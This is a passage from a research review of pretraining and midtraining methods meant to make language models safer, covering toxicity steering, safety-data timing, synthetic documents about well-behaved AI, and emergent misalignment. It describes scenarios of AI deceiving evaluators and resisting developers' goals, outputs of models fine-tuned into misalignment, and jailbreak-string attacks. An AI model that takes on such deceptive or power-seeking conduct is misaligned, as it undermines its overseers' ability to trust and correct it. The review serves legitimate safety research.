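| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
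|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained with toxic data started out worse but ended up better under every correction. The benefit from steering peaked at about 10% toxic data. With supervised fine-tuning, the difference was only about two points on each test, so the strongest evidence comes from preference optimisation and steering.

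Strong steering also damages the model, and it damaged the one trained with toxic data more. That model's loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. The results are more mixed when the models are compared at similar levels of damage, because the toxic data helped a lot on ToxiGen but hurt slightly on RealToxicityPrompts. With medium steering, the model trained with toxic data had a loss of 2.85 and scored 8.2 on ToxiGen and 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts. With strong steering, the clean model had a loss of 2.88 and scored 19.8 and 13.3.

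These experiments measure how easily a developer can correct a model, not how well the correction lasts, because Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune the corrected models again. Preference optimisation lowered the RealToxicityPrompts score by 33 points for the model trained with toxic data and by less than 2 for the clean model, so the first model responded much more to training. That responsiveness might also help an attacker. Anyone with the weights could also use a clear toxicity direction to make the model more toxic, much as they could supply the bad tag to a conditionally trained model.

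The closest the researchers came to an attack was searching for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests when added to the prompt. Without steering, these attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with toxic data. This difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance.

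Li and colleagues also labelled each pretraining sentence for toxicity, as in conditional training, using either a number or a short statement. Both kinds of label roughly halved the toxicity score on ToxiGen but made little difference on RealToxicityPrompts.

### Starting the safety data early or late

A developer who keeps harmful text and labels or rewrites it can also choose when in training to introduce it. Sam and colleagues tested this choice by training models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons from the SafeLM work after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text that the scorers had rated safe. The team trained one set of models with the harmfulness tag and one without.

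The model that never received the safety data was therefore trained only on safe text for all 600 billion tokens. It represents strict filtering, and the comparison includes no model trained on an ordinary, unfiltered corpus.

After pretraining, each model received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and then one pass of fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Sam and colleagues tested the models at all three stages, with ordinary decoding and with SafeBeam, which drops the partial answers most likely to precede the harmfulness tag.

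| Stage tested | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | 20%, or 0% and 20% (accounts differ) | 0% |

Among the base models with ordinary decoding, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' finding about strict filtering. Timing made the clearest difference after the GSM8K training, but the paper is inconsistent about the best starting point under ordinary decoding. It is given as about 20% in the discussion of the results, 0% or 20% in the figure caption and the conclusion, and 20% to 60% in the abstract. Only 20% is common to all of these, so the case for waiting at all is weak.

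The five repetitions behind each result with ordinary decoding also seem to be samples from the same model. If so, the error bands leave out variation between pretraining runs, which could matter when the differences are small. Repeating a run takes a lot of compute, since each one occupied 32 high-end processors for about a week.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from training on general text before it sees the safety data. For the models trained with the tag, another possible reason is that an earlier start exposes them to more tagged text, which is still harmful. Li and colleagues found that toxic text makes a model's default output worse but makes the model easier to steer. The same trade-off could explain why SafeBeam works best with the earliest start while ordinary decoding often doesn't.

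The comparison isn't matched, because models that start earlier also train on more safety data. The training mix included safety data for all 600 billion tokens with the 0% start, 480 billion with the 20% start and 240 billion with the 60% start. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters less for comparing 0% with 20%. If the 20% start really is safer, extra safety data can't be the reason, since that model saw less of it. But if 20% beats 60%, the cause could be the earlier start or the extra data. A matched comparison would give every model the same number of safety tokens, placed early, in the middle or late.

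Later starts also lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, from 12.7% for the 0% start to 10.0% for 20% and 5.8% for 60%. The model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. The rewritten pages were designed to preserve the information in harmful ones, so models that went without them may have missed many ordinary facts. The average over seven tests varied much less, from 35.6% to 37.2%. Under ordinary decoding, earlier starts also made the models more willing to answer harmless requests.

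The results differed again for attacks that add an optimised string to the prompt. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the one that started at 0%, but the start time made no noticeable difference with ordinary decoding. So even for a developer who plans to use SafeBeam, the best start depends on which threat matters most.

These tests used only benign fine-tuning. According to *exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a funding proposal for related experiments, one pass through GSM8K is 7,500 examples, or about 4 million tokens. This is less than 0.001% of the pretraining budget, and O'Brien and colleagues used about 75 times as much text to try to restore missing knowledge. Sam and colleagues didn't try harmful or narrow fine-tuning, so the best start time against either is unknown. The funding proposal includes tests of both.

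### Recognising harm and avoiding it

Sam and colleagues also used probes to check how well each model separated safe from unsafe text internally. They trained each probe on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web pages, using the model's final-layer activations at the last token of each page. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random unsafe page above a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

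Starting the safety data earlier improved the separation slightly without the tag and more clearly with it. The highest score came from models trained with the tag from the beginning. But scores ranged only from about 0.78 to 0.83, and even the models trained without the safety data separated the pages fairly well. GPT-4o-mini supplied the harm labels, so the probes measure agreement with those labels.

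The base model with the clearest internal separation received safety data from the start of pretraining, but the base models that were safest under ordinary decoding first received it 20% or 60% of the way through. Tian and colleagues found a similar gap between internal separation and safe behaviour after harmful fine-tuning. Early labels may therefore improve a model's ability to recognise harm more than its tendency to avoid it.

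## January 2026: adding text about AI systems that behave well

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues changed only the text about AI systems, whereas Maini and colleagues had rewritten harmful web text on any subject. When a prompt tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts how such a system would behave, mainly from what people have written about AI. This writing ranges from science fiction about murderous computers to technical papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. If most of it describes AI systems misbehaving, the model may predict misbehaviour, and an assistant built on those predictions would then misbehave.

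This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment. It relies on out-of-context learning, in which a model absorbs a statement during training and acts on it later in a different setting. Suppose that many articles describe an invented assistant that always answers in German. A model trained on them might answer in German when a prompt casts it as that assistant, even if none of the articles contained a sample conversation. The safety literature could add to the problem, and Tice and colleagues said their own blog post might too. By the same mechanism, text about trustworthy AI systems should make a model more trustworthy.

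### Four training corpora

Tice and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion. The midtraining mix included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would be used to the format of the test. The four main models differed in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary corpus.
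- The filtered model trained on a corpus with most text about AI removed.
- The misaligned-document model trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.
- The aligned-document model trained on the ordinary corpus plus the same proportion of documents about AI systems that behave well.

The filter used a list of keywords to remove any document that named an AI company, a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that contained both a word for an intelligent machine and a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". In total, it removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating the remaining text. They wanted to miss as little as possible, so they accepted many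 false alarms, including a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on professional networking.

The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of their own test questions, each describing an AI that must choose between an aligned and a misaligned option. For each question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The formats included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each document had to explain why the AI chose its action and rejected the alternative, without copying the wording of the test's answers.

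One aligned document summarises a film about an AI named Lumen, which designs its own successors and decides to work on their values before their power. In another, written as a textbook chapter, an AI finds and reports a security gap that would let it keep its access after losing permission. The models wrote nearly 15 million documents in total, or about 11 billion tokens. That is roughly 2 million tokens of aligned text per question.

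### The two-choice test

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions from texts about AI risk. The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 questions from blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and the scenario *AI 2027*. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety. The researchers generated no documents for these questions, which therefore test whether the effect carries over to new dilemmas.

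In one question, the model is told it is an AI designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals in its developers' specification, although the model's own preferences may then disappear. Or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own values while appearing aligned to evaluators. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned option. Tice and colleagues averaged this rate over four prompt wordings and both answer orders.

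They validated the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A strong model can therefore tell which answer counts as misaligned, though a few of the labels are debatable. In one question, the supposedly aligned answer has the AI pass on safety information through a channel it has no permission to use. But this also means a model can score well by knowing which answer people want, regardless of what it would do if it were really designing a successor.

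Rates near 50% are hard to interpret, because a model that guesses at random also scores 50%. If a model guesses on a share $g$ of the questions and picks the misaligned option on a share $q$ of the others, its expected rate is

$$m = \frac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,q$$

Suppose that two models each pick the misaligned option on 30% of the questions they don't guess. If one guesses on 75% of the test and the other on 5%, they will score 45% and 31%. The second model looks better aligned only because it guesses less. Guessing has less effect on very low or very high scores. A model that scores 9%, for example, can be guessing on at most 18% of the questions, because about half of its guesses would be misaligned.

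### Results before post-training

| Base model | Misalignment, questions with matching documents | Misalignment, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

Adding the aligned documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over almost fully to the textbook questions. Filtering out text about AI helped much less. Doing both gave 4% on each set, only slightly better than adding the aligned documents alone, so a developer could skip the filtering.

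The evidence that ordinary text about AI makes models misaligned is weaker. The filtered model scored lower than the unfiltered one, but the filter removed friendly and neutral text about AI as well as hostile text, so the result doesn't establish that negative portrayals caused the difference. The two models' scores also match the 45% and 31% in the invented example above, so guessing could explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because on a separate set of personality questions the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's. The misaligned documents raised the rate by six points on the questions they were written for and didn't change it on the textbook questions.

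### Results after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which was adapted from the Olmo 3 recipe and included no reinforcement learning. They trained twice on 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens in all, and then on some 260,000 to 270,000 pairs of ranked answers.

With a system prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, the filtered model 28%, and the aligned-document model 9%. With no description of the model's character, the rates were 35% for the unfiltered model and 13% for the aligned-document model. The advantage from the aligned documents had shrunk from 36 points in the base models to 22 or 24, depending on the prompt, but remained large.

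Post-training had made the aligned-document model slightly worse, since its rate beforehand was 9%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject between the synthetic documents and the post-training safety conversations. That mismatch also limits the comparison with the unfiltered model, whose post-training contained little that addressed the test directly. Its 34% is therefore not a fair measure of what post-training can do when it targets the same behaviour.

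### Moving the documents to the end of training

Tice and colleagues also trained models that received only about 500 million tokens of the documents, either during midtraining or in a short extra run afterward. The rates below are for the questions with matching documents.

| Documents and stage | Base model | Post-trained, no description of character | Post-trained, helpful, honest and harmless prompt |
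|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, extra run only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, extra run only | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

In the base models, later documents had a stronger effect in both directions. The misaligned rates of 67.2% and 73.5% are far above chance, and the corresponding rates on the textbook questions were 59.8% and 67.9%. Guessing can't produce these rates, so they are better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the main experiment's results.

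Post-training changed the order. Without a description of its character, the model with aligned documents throughout rose by only 4 points, compared with 18 for the model with documents in midtraining and 14 for the one with the extra run. If post-training counts as a mild test of durability, this is the study's best evidence that adding aligned documents early makes a disposition last, although the early model had also read eleven times as much aligned text, which could explain the difference equally well.

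The two models given the added text late received the same amount of it, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. The extra-run model, which got the text later, ended up giving misaligned answers 15.2% of the time, against 24.2% for the midtraining model, and its rate rose by fewer points. If earlier learning lasted longer, one would expect the opposite. The ranking reverses when the increase is measured in odds, which grew about fivefold for the midtraining model and about twentyfold for the extra-run model, whose rate started near zero. With the filtered corpus and the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, both models were at about 12.5%. These results show no clear advantage to adding the text earlier.

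Late insertion is also much more convenient for developers, because the extra run needs only an existing base model and 1 billion tokens. A team can revise the documents and try again without repeating the pretraining. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000, and a frontier model would cost far more. They also found that misalignment rates usually settled early in midtraining, which suggests that less data might have been enough.

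The model that received the misaligned documents throughout had the highest misalignment rate of the four main base models. Surprisingly, after post-training its rate was 26.9%, lower than the unfiltered model's 34.9%. Tice and colleagues point to Li and colleagues' finding that toxic text in pretraining made toxicity easier to correct later. On this account, the model learned a clear concept of AI misbehaviour, which post-training could then suppress.

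That explanation does not easily account for the other two models, which read the same kind of misaligned text and remained worse than the unfiltered model after identical post-training. They read much less of it, though, and a clear concept may take more than 500 million tokens to form. However, the first model's rate had already begun to fall substantially in the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, before post-training could have suppressed anything and while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues say they have no obvious explanation. The result could also be due to chance, since there was only one training run per corpus.

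Whatever its cause, this result complicates the idea that early training text sets a prior that post-training only adjusts. Ranking the base models by their misalignment rates would have given the wrong order for the post-trained models.

### The cost to general ability

The unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven tests of general ability after post-training. The aligned-document model averaged 45%, and both versions with late documents averaged 47%. Tice and colleagues describe these drops as minimal.

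Some scores fell more than the average did. When the documents were included throughout training, the score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, it fell from 66% to 55%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The score for school mathematics fell from 35% to 30%, while the score for instruction following didn't change.

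It is hard to know how much of this the documents caused. When the same documents went into the filtered corpus, scores on ARC-Easy and PIQA held up fairly well (84% and 66%), but mathematics dropped to 24%. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout also did badly on PIQA, at 54%. If aligned text damaged a particular skill, the same benchmarks should fall each time. The losses are scattered instead, which looks more like variation between runs, perhaps from the reshuffled order of the training data. Still, a loss of a few points matters in a model that scores only 49% to begin with.

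### A long run of harmless fine-tuning

To see whether the effect would last, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on 1.86 million harmless conversations (728 million tokens) made up of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. By comparison, Sam and colleagues' benign test was one pass through about 7,500 GSM8K mathematics problems.

All the models roughly kept the level of misalignment they had reached at the end of post-training. If alignment were elastic in the sense of Ji and colleagues, each model should have drifted back towards its own base rate, with the unfiltered model rising from about 35% towards 45% and the aligned-document model falling from 13% towards 9%.

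An earlier draft reached the opposite conclusion. In December 2025, Tice and colleagues reported that about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning had returned the unfiltered and misaligned-document models to their base rates, while the filtered and aligned-document models stayed aligned or improved. They presented this as evidence that pretraining provides "alignment-in-depth". After the larger test, they withdrew the claim in a footnote, saying that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The withdrawn result had been the most direct evidence that early data protects models against later fine-tuning.

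The published paper still concludes that alignment pretraining is robust to benign fine-tuning. This is true in the sense that the low misalignment rate persisted through a long stretch of further training. But the unfiltered model's higher rate persisted too, so the result can't show which model resists change better. The aligned-document model still had the lower rate after fine-tuning, although the models did not differ in how much their rates changed.

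The fine-tuning was also long but otherwise mild. The multiple-choice questions had already been used in midtraining and post-training, and the Python exercises came from the Olmo 3 post-training data, so further training on them would not necessarily change the models' behaviour much. In the SafeLM experiments, much less fine-tuning on mathematics undid much of the models' safety tuning. However, those experiments counted harmful answers to harmful requests, while Tice and colleagues counted choices between two descriptions of what an AI might do, and fine-tuning may not change both behaviours equally easily. Tice and colleagues did not test openly harmful fine-tuning or benign data very different from the models' earlier training data, and a separate test with narrow fine-tuning found no protection.

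Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the effect of later training that conflicted with what a model had learned in midtraining. They invented a trading world in which an AI dispatcher chooses which ship to send on a voyage. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship. In later decisions where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13%.

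This made-up task is very different from deception or power-seeking, and neither motive is harmful. But the result suggests that tests made up only of questions, such as a two-choice questionnaire about an AI's conduct, could miss a change in a model's decisions. In conversation, the model with the 164 conflicting examples recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as the one without them, even though its decisions had changed completely.

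### How general the effect is

The researchers wrote the aligned documents from their own test questions, and said so. This was a sensible way to find out whether the mechanism exists at all, but it makes the drop from 45% to 9% more like the result of teaching to the test than of building good character.

The textbook questions partly address this objection, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same sorts of dilemma, so only the source material was new. In the published examples, the aligned option tends to include a drawback introduced by "even though" or "even if", while the misaligned one often includes a justification beginning with "since" or "reasoning that". A model that had learned to associate AI systems with modest, self-denying choices could use these cues on any question of this type, though it is unknown whether these models did so.

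Tice and colleagues also tried adding two other kinds of documents about good AI systems, and both did much worse on the test than the targeted documents. The first kind was public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, such as one who travels with Huckleberry Finn. The second was nearly 29,000 short stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special token that the model had never seen before. But when the prompt told the model that it was this being, its misalignment rate was lower than the unfiltered model's, which is some evidence that stories can give a character a good reputation.

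Tice and colleagues suggest that novels are mostly plot and scenery, and that a small model may struggle to generalize from a loyal character in a novel to an AI that refuses to copy its own weights. Both explanations are plausible, but the similarity of the targeted documents to the test is just as good an explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be the main one.

The personality tests also point to a narrow effect. Before post-training, the aligned documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely affected broad traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the darker traits. A model could have learned how a well-behaved AI acts in the dilemmas described in the safety literature without changing noticeably in other ways.

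The error margins cover variation between the eight versions of each prompt, but not between training runs, because Tice and colleagues could afford to train only one model on each corpus. A gap as large as 34% versus 9% is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs, especially since several other models trained with aligned documents also scored low. Chance could easily explain differences of a few points, including some of those between early and late insertion.

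### What a model without the documents can reach

Tice and colleagues also tested three existing models of about 7 billion parameters on the questions with matching documents. None had been trained on the team's synthetic documents.

| Post-trained model | No description of character | Helpful, honest and harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 35% | 34% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 13% | 9% |
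| Llama-2 7B | 44% | 19% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17% | 8% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 15% | 13% |

Without a description of character, the two OLMo models came within a few points of the aligned-document model. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, OLMo-2 did slightly better than the aligned-document model (7.7% against 9.3%). With the same prompt, its lead was larger on the textbook questions (3.7% against 7.1%).

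This isn't a controlled comparison. The OLMo models are far more capable, solving 79% and 86% of the school mathematics problems, while the unfiltered model solved 35%. Their training also differed in many ways, and a more capable model may be better at spotting the answer that people want. But the comparison shows that a model of this size can reach a low misalignment rate without the synthetic documents. Much of the 25-point advantage over the unfiltered model may therefore come from how poorly that model did, and better training in other respects might have closed most of the gap. How effective the early data looks depends on the choice of baseline, as it does with SafeHold and other defences added after pretraining.

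The most important missing comparison is a model that receives the aligned documents after post-training. Tice and colleagues tried inserting the documents at different points, but always before the model learned to be an assistant. They could have taken the finished unfiltered model, trained it on the same 500 million tokens of documents, and then given it the same fine-tuning as the others. Or they could have turned the documents into conversations and added them to the post-training data, which would also have corrected the mismatch in subject matter.

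*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) shows how to set up the second kind of comparison for a different value, compassion towards animals. It tests whether documents generalise better than the usual fine-tuning examples, using two datasets with similar content, one of ordinary documents and one of questions with compassionate answers. Tice and colleagues made no such comparison, so although their results give developers good reason to try training on aligned documents, they give no reason to think the documents must come before post-training.

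## Early 2026: narrow fine-tuning and reasoning training as harder tests

Harmless fine-tuning left the misalignment rates of Tice and colleagues' models roughly unchanged, so it couldn't show whether aligned documents make a model harder to misalign. Two experiments from early 2026 were harder tests. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmful advice, and OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, trained a larger model on some of the same documents and then trained it to reason.

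### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained version of each of their four main models on three datasets from earlier work on emergent misalignment. In all three, people ask innocent questions and get harmful answers written by GPT-4o. One dataset contains plausible but wrong medical advice, and the other two contain advice that encourages needless risks with money and in extreme sports. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same datasets, reports that they contain 18,447 conversations in total.

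The fine-tuning method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\, BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$, which was 32, limits how many independent directions the change can have. A square matrix with 4,096 rows contains about 16.8 million numbers, while its adapter contains about 262,000 (1.6%). This version is called "rank-stabilised" because it divides by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$, which keeps the adapter's effect from shrinking too much at higher ranks. Tice and colleagues put adapters on every weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers, so the fine-tuning could change the model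 at every depth.

They then asked the fine-tuned models the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. GPT-4o judged the answers, with the same cut-offs (below 30 for alignment, above 50 for coherence).

All four models became broadly misaligned after training on each of the three datasets. The rates of misalignment varied between models, but no pretraining corpus consistently led to lower rates than the others. After the financial training, the aligned-document model answered the question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity. After the medical training, the filtered model said men should hold most decision-making power. After the sports training, the unfiltered model suggested car theft and drug dealing to someone who wanted to make money quickly.

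The fine-tuned models also chose the misaligned option much more often on the two-choice questions about AI conduct. Tice and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that those questions measure real misalignment. But the result also counts against the aligned documents as protection, because the team had based them on many of these questions, and fine-tuning on bad advice about other subjects still raised the misalignment rate.

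They conclude that alignment pretraining gives no meaningful resistance to this kind of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which uses the same datasets and scoring rule, also cites the experiment as a negative result for attempts at prevention during pretraining.

The result is strong evidence against a large, reliable benefit, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. Tice and colleagues had only one pretrained model per corpus, and emergent misalignment can vary a lot between fine-tuning runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds, and only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently. Larger models were more susceptible.

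Schreiber and Goldstein also found that broad misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has almost finished learning the narrow task. With medical data, stopping early prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Aligned documents might therefore delay misalignment without lowering its final rate. Tice and colleagues could not have detected such a delay because they compared the models only before and after fine-tuning.

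Even a large initial difference between the models could disappear this way. On the two-choice questions, the aligned-document model had a misalignment rate of 13% before the bad advice, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Suppose, for illustration, that each example of bad advice raises the odds of a misaligned answer by 1%. The aligned-document model would then reach the unfiltered model's starting rate after about 130 examples. Each dataset has about 6,000 examples, so both models would be almost completely misaligned by the end, and a test given only before and after the fine-tuning would not detect a delay this short.

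### Why the documents may not have helped

Tice and colleagues didn't test why the protection failed. There are at least three plausible hypotheses, and more than one could be true.

One possible explanation is that the documents covered the wrong subject. They describe AI systems that accept oversight and decline chances to gain power, while the fine-tuning data shows an assistant giving bad advice to ordinary people. If so, documents about conscientious doctors' assistants and financial advisers should protect better, and the existing documents should at least protect the behaviour they describe. The rise on the two-choice questions counts against the second prediction but doesn't refute it, because the aligned-document model might still have risen less than the others.

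The type of task may matter more than the subject in determining where misalignment spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination of subject and task, such as medical advice or financial tutoring, and then tested them on the other combinations. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. A document about an AI system's decision on its own shutdown differs from an advice conversation in both task and subject. If protection spreads the way misalignment does, documents that show assistants advising people well might help against fine-tuning on bad medical advice, even if they never mention medicine.

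Another hypothesis is that training on bad advice makes the model adopt a different character. The aligned documents may improve a base model's idea of an AI assistant without removing its ability to play a reckless adviser. Thousands of examples of reckless advice would then select the adviser. This predicts that a better alignment prior makes little difference once the examples clearly fit a different character. It also predicts that bad answers do less damage if the context gives them an innocent explanation. Betley and colleagues found this when users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching.

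Some outside evidence supports this. Askin and colleagues cite several studies that link emergent misalignment to directions in a model's activations that resemble personas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a test of research sabotage when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. So good behaviour can be tied to one character and weaker in others. But Askin and colleagues also cite work that attributes emergent misalignment to the erosion of earlier safety training, an explanation that doesn't require a second character. Tice and colleagues released their models, so other researchers could check whether the four have similar persona directions before fine-tuning on bad advice, and whether the fine-tuning moves each model the same distance along them.

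It's also possible that broad misalignment takes so small a change to the weights that differences in pretraining hardly matter. A rank-32 adapter was enough to cause it in all four models. If this is right, the models should differ only under much weaker attacks, with fewer examples or a lower rank. Tice and colleagues tested only one rank, so their results don't show how close any of the models came to resisting. This hypothesis is compatible with the previous one, because switching to a character the model already knows may need little training.

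Pretraining data can affect how far misalignment spreads, at least in an artificial setting. Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on invented tasks, each with two valid answers, and arbitrarily labelled one answer aligned and the other misaligned. They taught the model to give the aligned answers, then fine-tuned it to give misaligned ones for a single combination of subject and task. For a hard task, misalignment spread further when more of the pretraining examples had been misaligned. Because neither answer is actually harmful, the experiment tests how habits generalise and has no bearing on whether a model can learn good values. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the negative result from Tice and colleagues holds in general.

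They fine-tuned only the four main models, not the ones that received aligned documents in midtraining or in a short extra run, although documents added late in training had changed the base models most. They also did not test a share of aligned text above about 1% or a model larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

### Preparing a model for bad data

In September 2026, O'Brien and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, returned to the same advice datasets. Their documents describe a special mode in which AI systems may misbehave so that researchers can study them. Outside this mode, the systems behave normally. The mode's name is an invented token with no prior meaning. In one document, an AI in this mode plays down the symptoms of a heart attack, and a researcher notes that it would normally send the person to emergency care.

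The full procedure had four steps:

1. Midtrain Nemotron 3 Super, a base model from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters, on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million tokens of earlier pretraining data.
2. Teach it to chat with 200,000 ordinary conversations that never mention the mode.
3. Fine-tune it on the bad advice, with a system prompt that places the model in the special mode.
4. Test it with a system prompt that leaves the mode out.

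The model is meant to attribute the bad advice to the mode rather than to its own character. The table shows misalignment rates for a model midtrained on documents about risky advice, rogue AI behaviour and misuse by people. The last three rows are for the same model when the test prompt says it is in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode, without using the invented token.

| Model and test prompt | Bad advice on new questions | Average of six broader tests |
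|---|---|---|
| No special documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Special documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Special documents, "quarantine" | 51% | 37% |
| Special documents, "sandbox" | 38% | 27% |
| Special documents, "simulation" | 43% | 33% |

The model in the first row had the same kind of system prompt during fine-tuning, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the improvement. Midtraining can therefore reduce the spread of misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. Documents only about rogue behaviour, or only about misuse, also helped against bad advice, which weakens the hypothesis that documents have to match the subject of the attack. The method's overall success fits the hypothesis about characters, because the documents supply another explanation for the bad answers.

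However, the protection disappears easily. Before fine-tuning on the bad advice, the model was almost never misaligned under any of the four prompts. Afterwards, a single ordinary word resembling the mode's name brought back much of the misbehaviour, and "quarantine" brought back nearly all of it.

Inoculation prompting is an alternative that takes much less compute because it needs no midtraining. During fine-tuning on the bad advice, the developer uses a system prompt to tell the model that it is an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice. The developer removes this prompt before using the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, inoculation prompting worked better than midtraining when the model was tested on new advice questions, and about equally well on the broader tests.

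One of their controls is close to Tice and colleagues' documents. It describes AI systems that behave well both inside and outside the special mode, even when misbehaviour would be plausible. Two other controls describe an AI with a harmless quirk while in the mode, which is to relate every question to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, models trained on these three sets of documents had misalignment rates about 13 points below the baseline on the broader tests and 9 points below on new advice questions. Text about baking doesn't teach good conduct, so at least part of this benefit must come from having a named mode at all. All three controls failed when the researchers replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice.

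The main set of documents did better in that test. Without protection, the reward pushed misalignment close to its maximum. With the documents, misalignment stayed near zero outside the special mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when the reward also covered following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better.

The method's effect also depends on model size and the number of documents, in ways nobody can yet predict. It had no consistent effect in a 30-billion-parameter model. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced misalignment on the broader tests but not noticeably on new advice questions. More documents didn't always help either. In a separate series of 120-billion-parameter models, the misalignment rate on the broader tests was lowest, at 19%, with 300 million tokens of documents, and rose to 26% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and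 colleagues suspect that with so much text about misbehaviour, the model retains the misbehaviour better than the condition attached to it.

Whoever fine-tunes the model also has to put it in the special mode. A developer who knows which batch of training data is flawed can do this, but someone who has downloaded the weights and wants a misaligned model would not use the mode. The method therefore protects against accidents much better than against attacks.

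### Reasoning training at OpenAI

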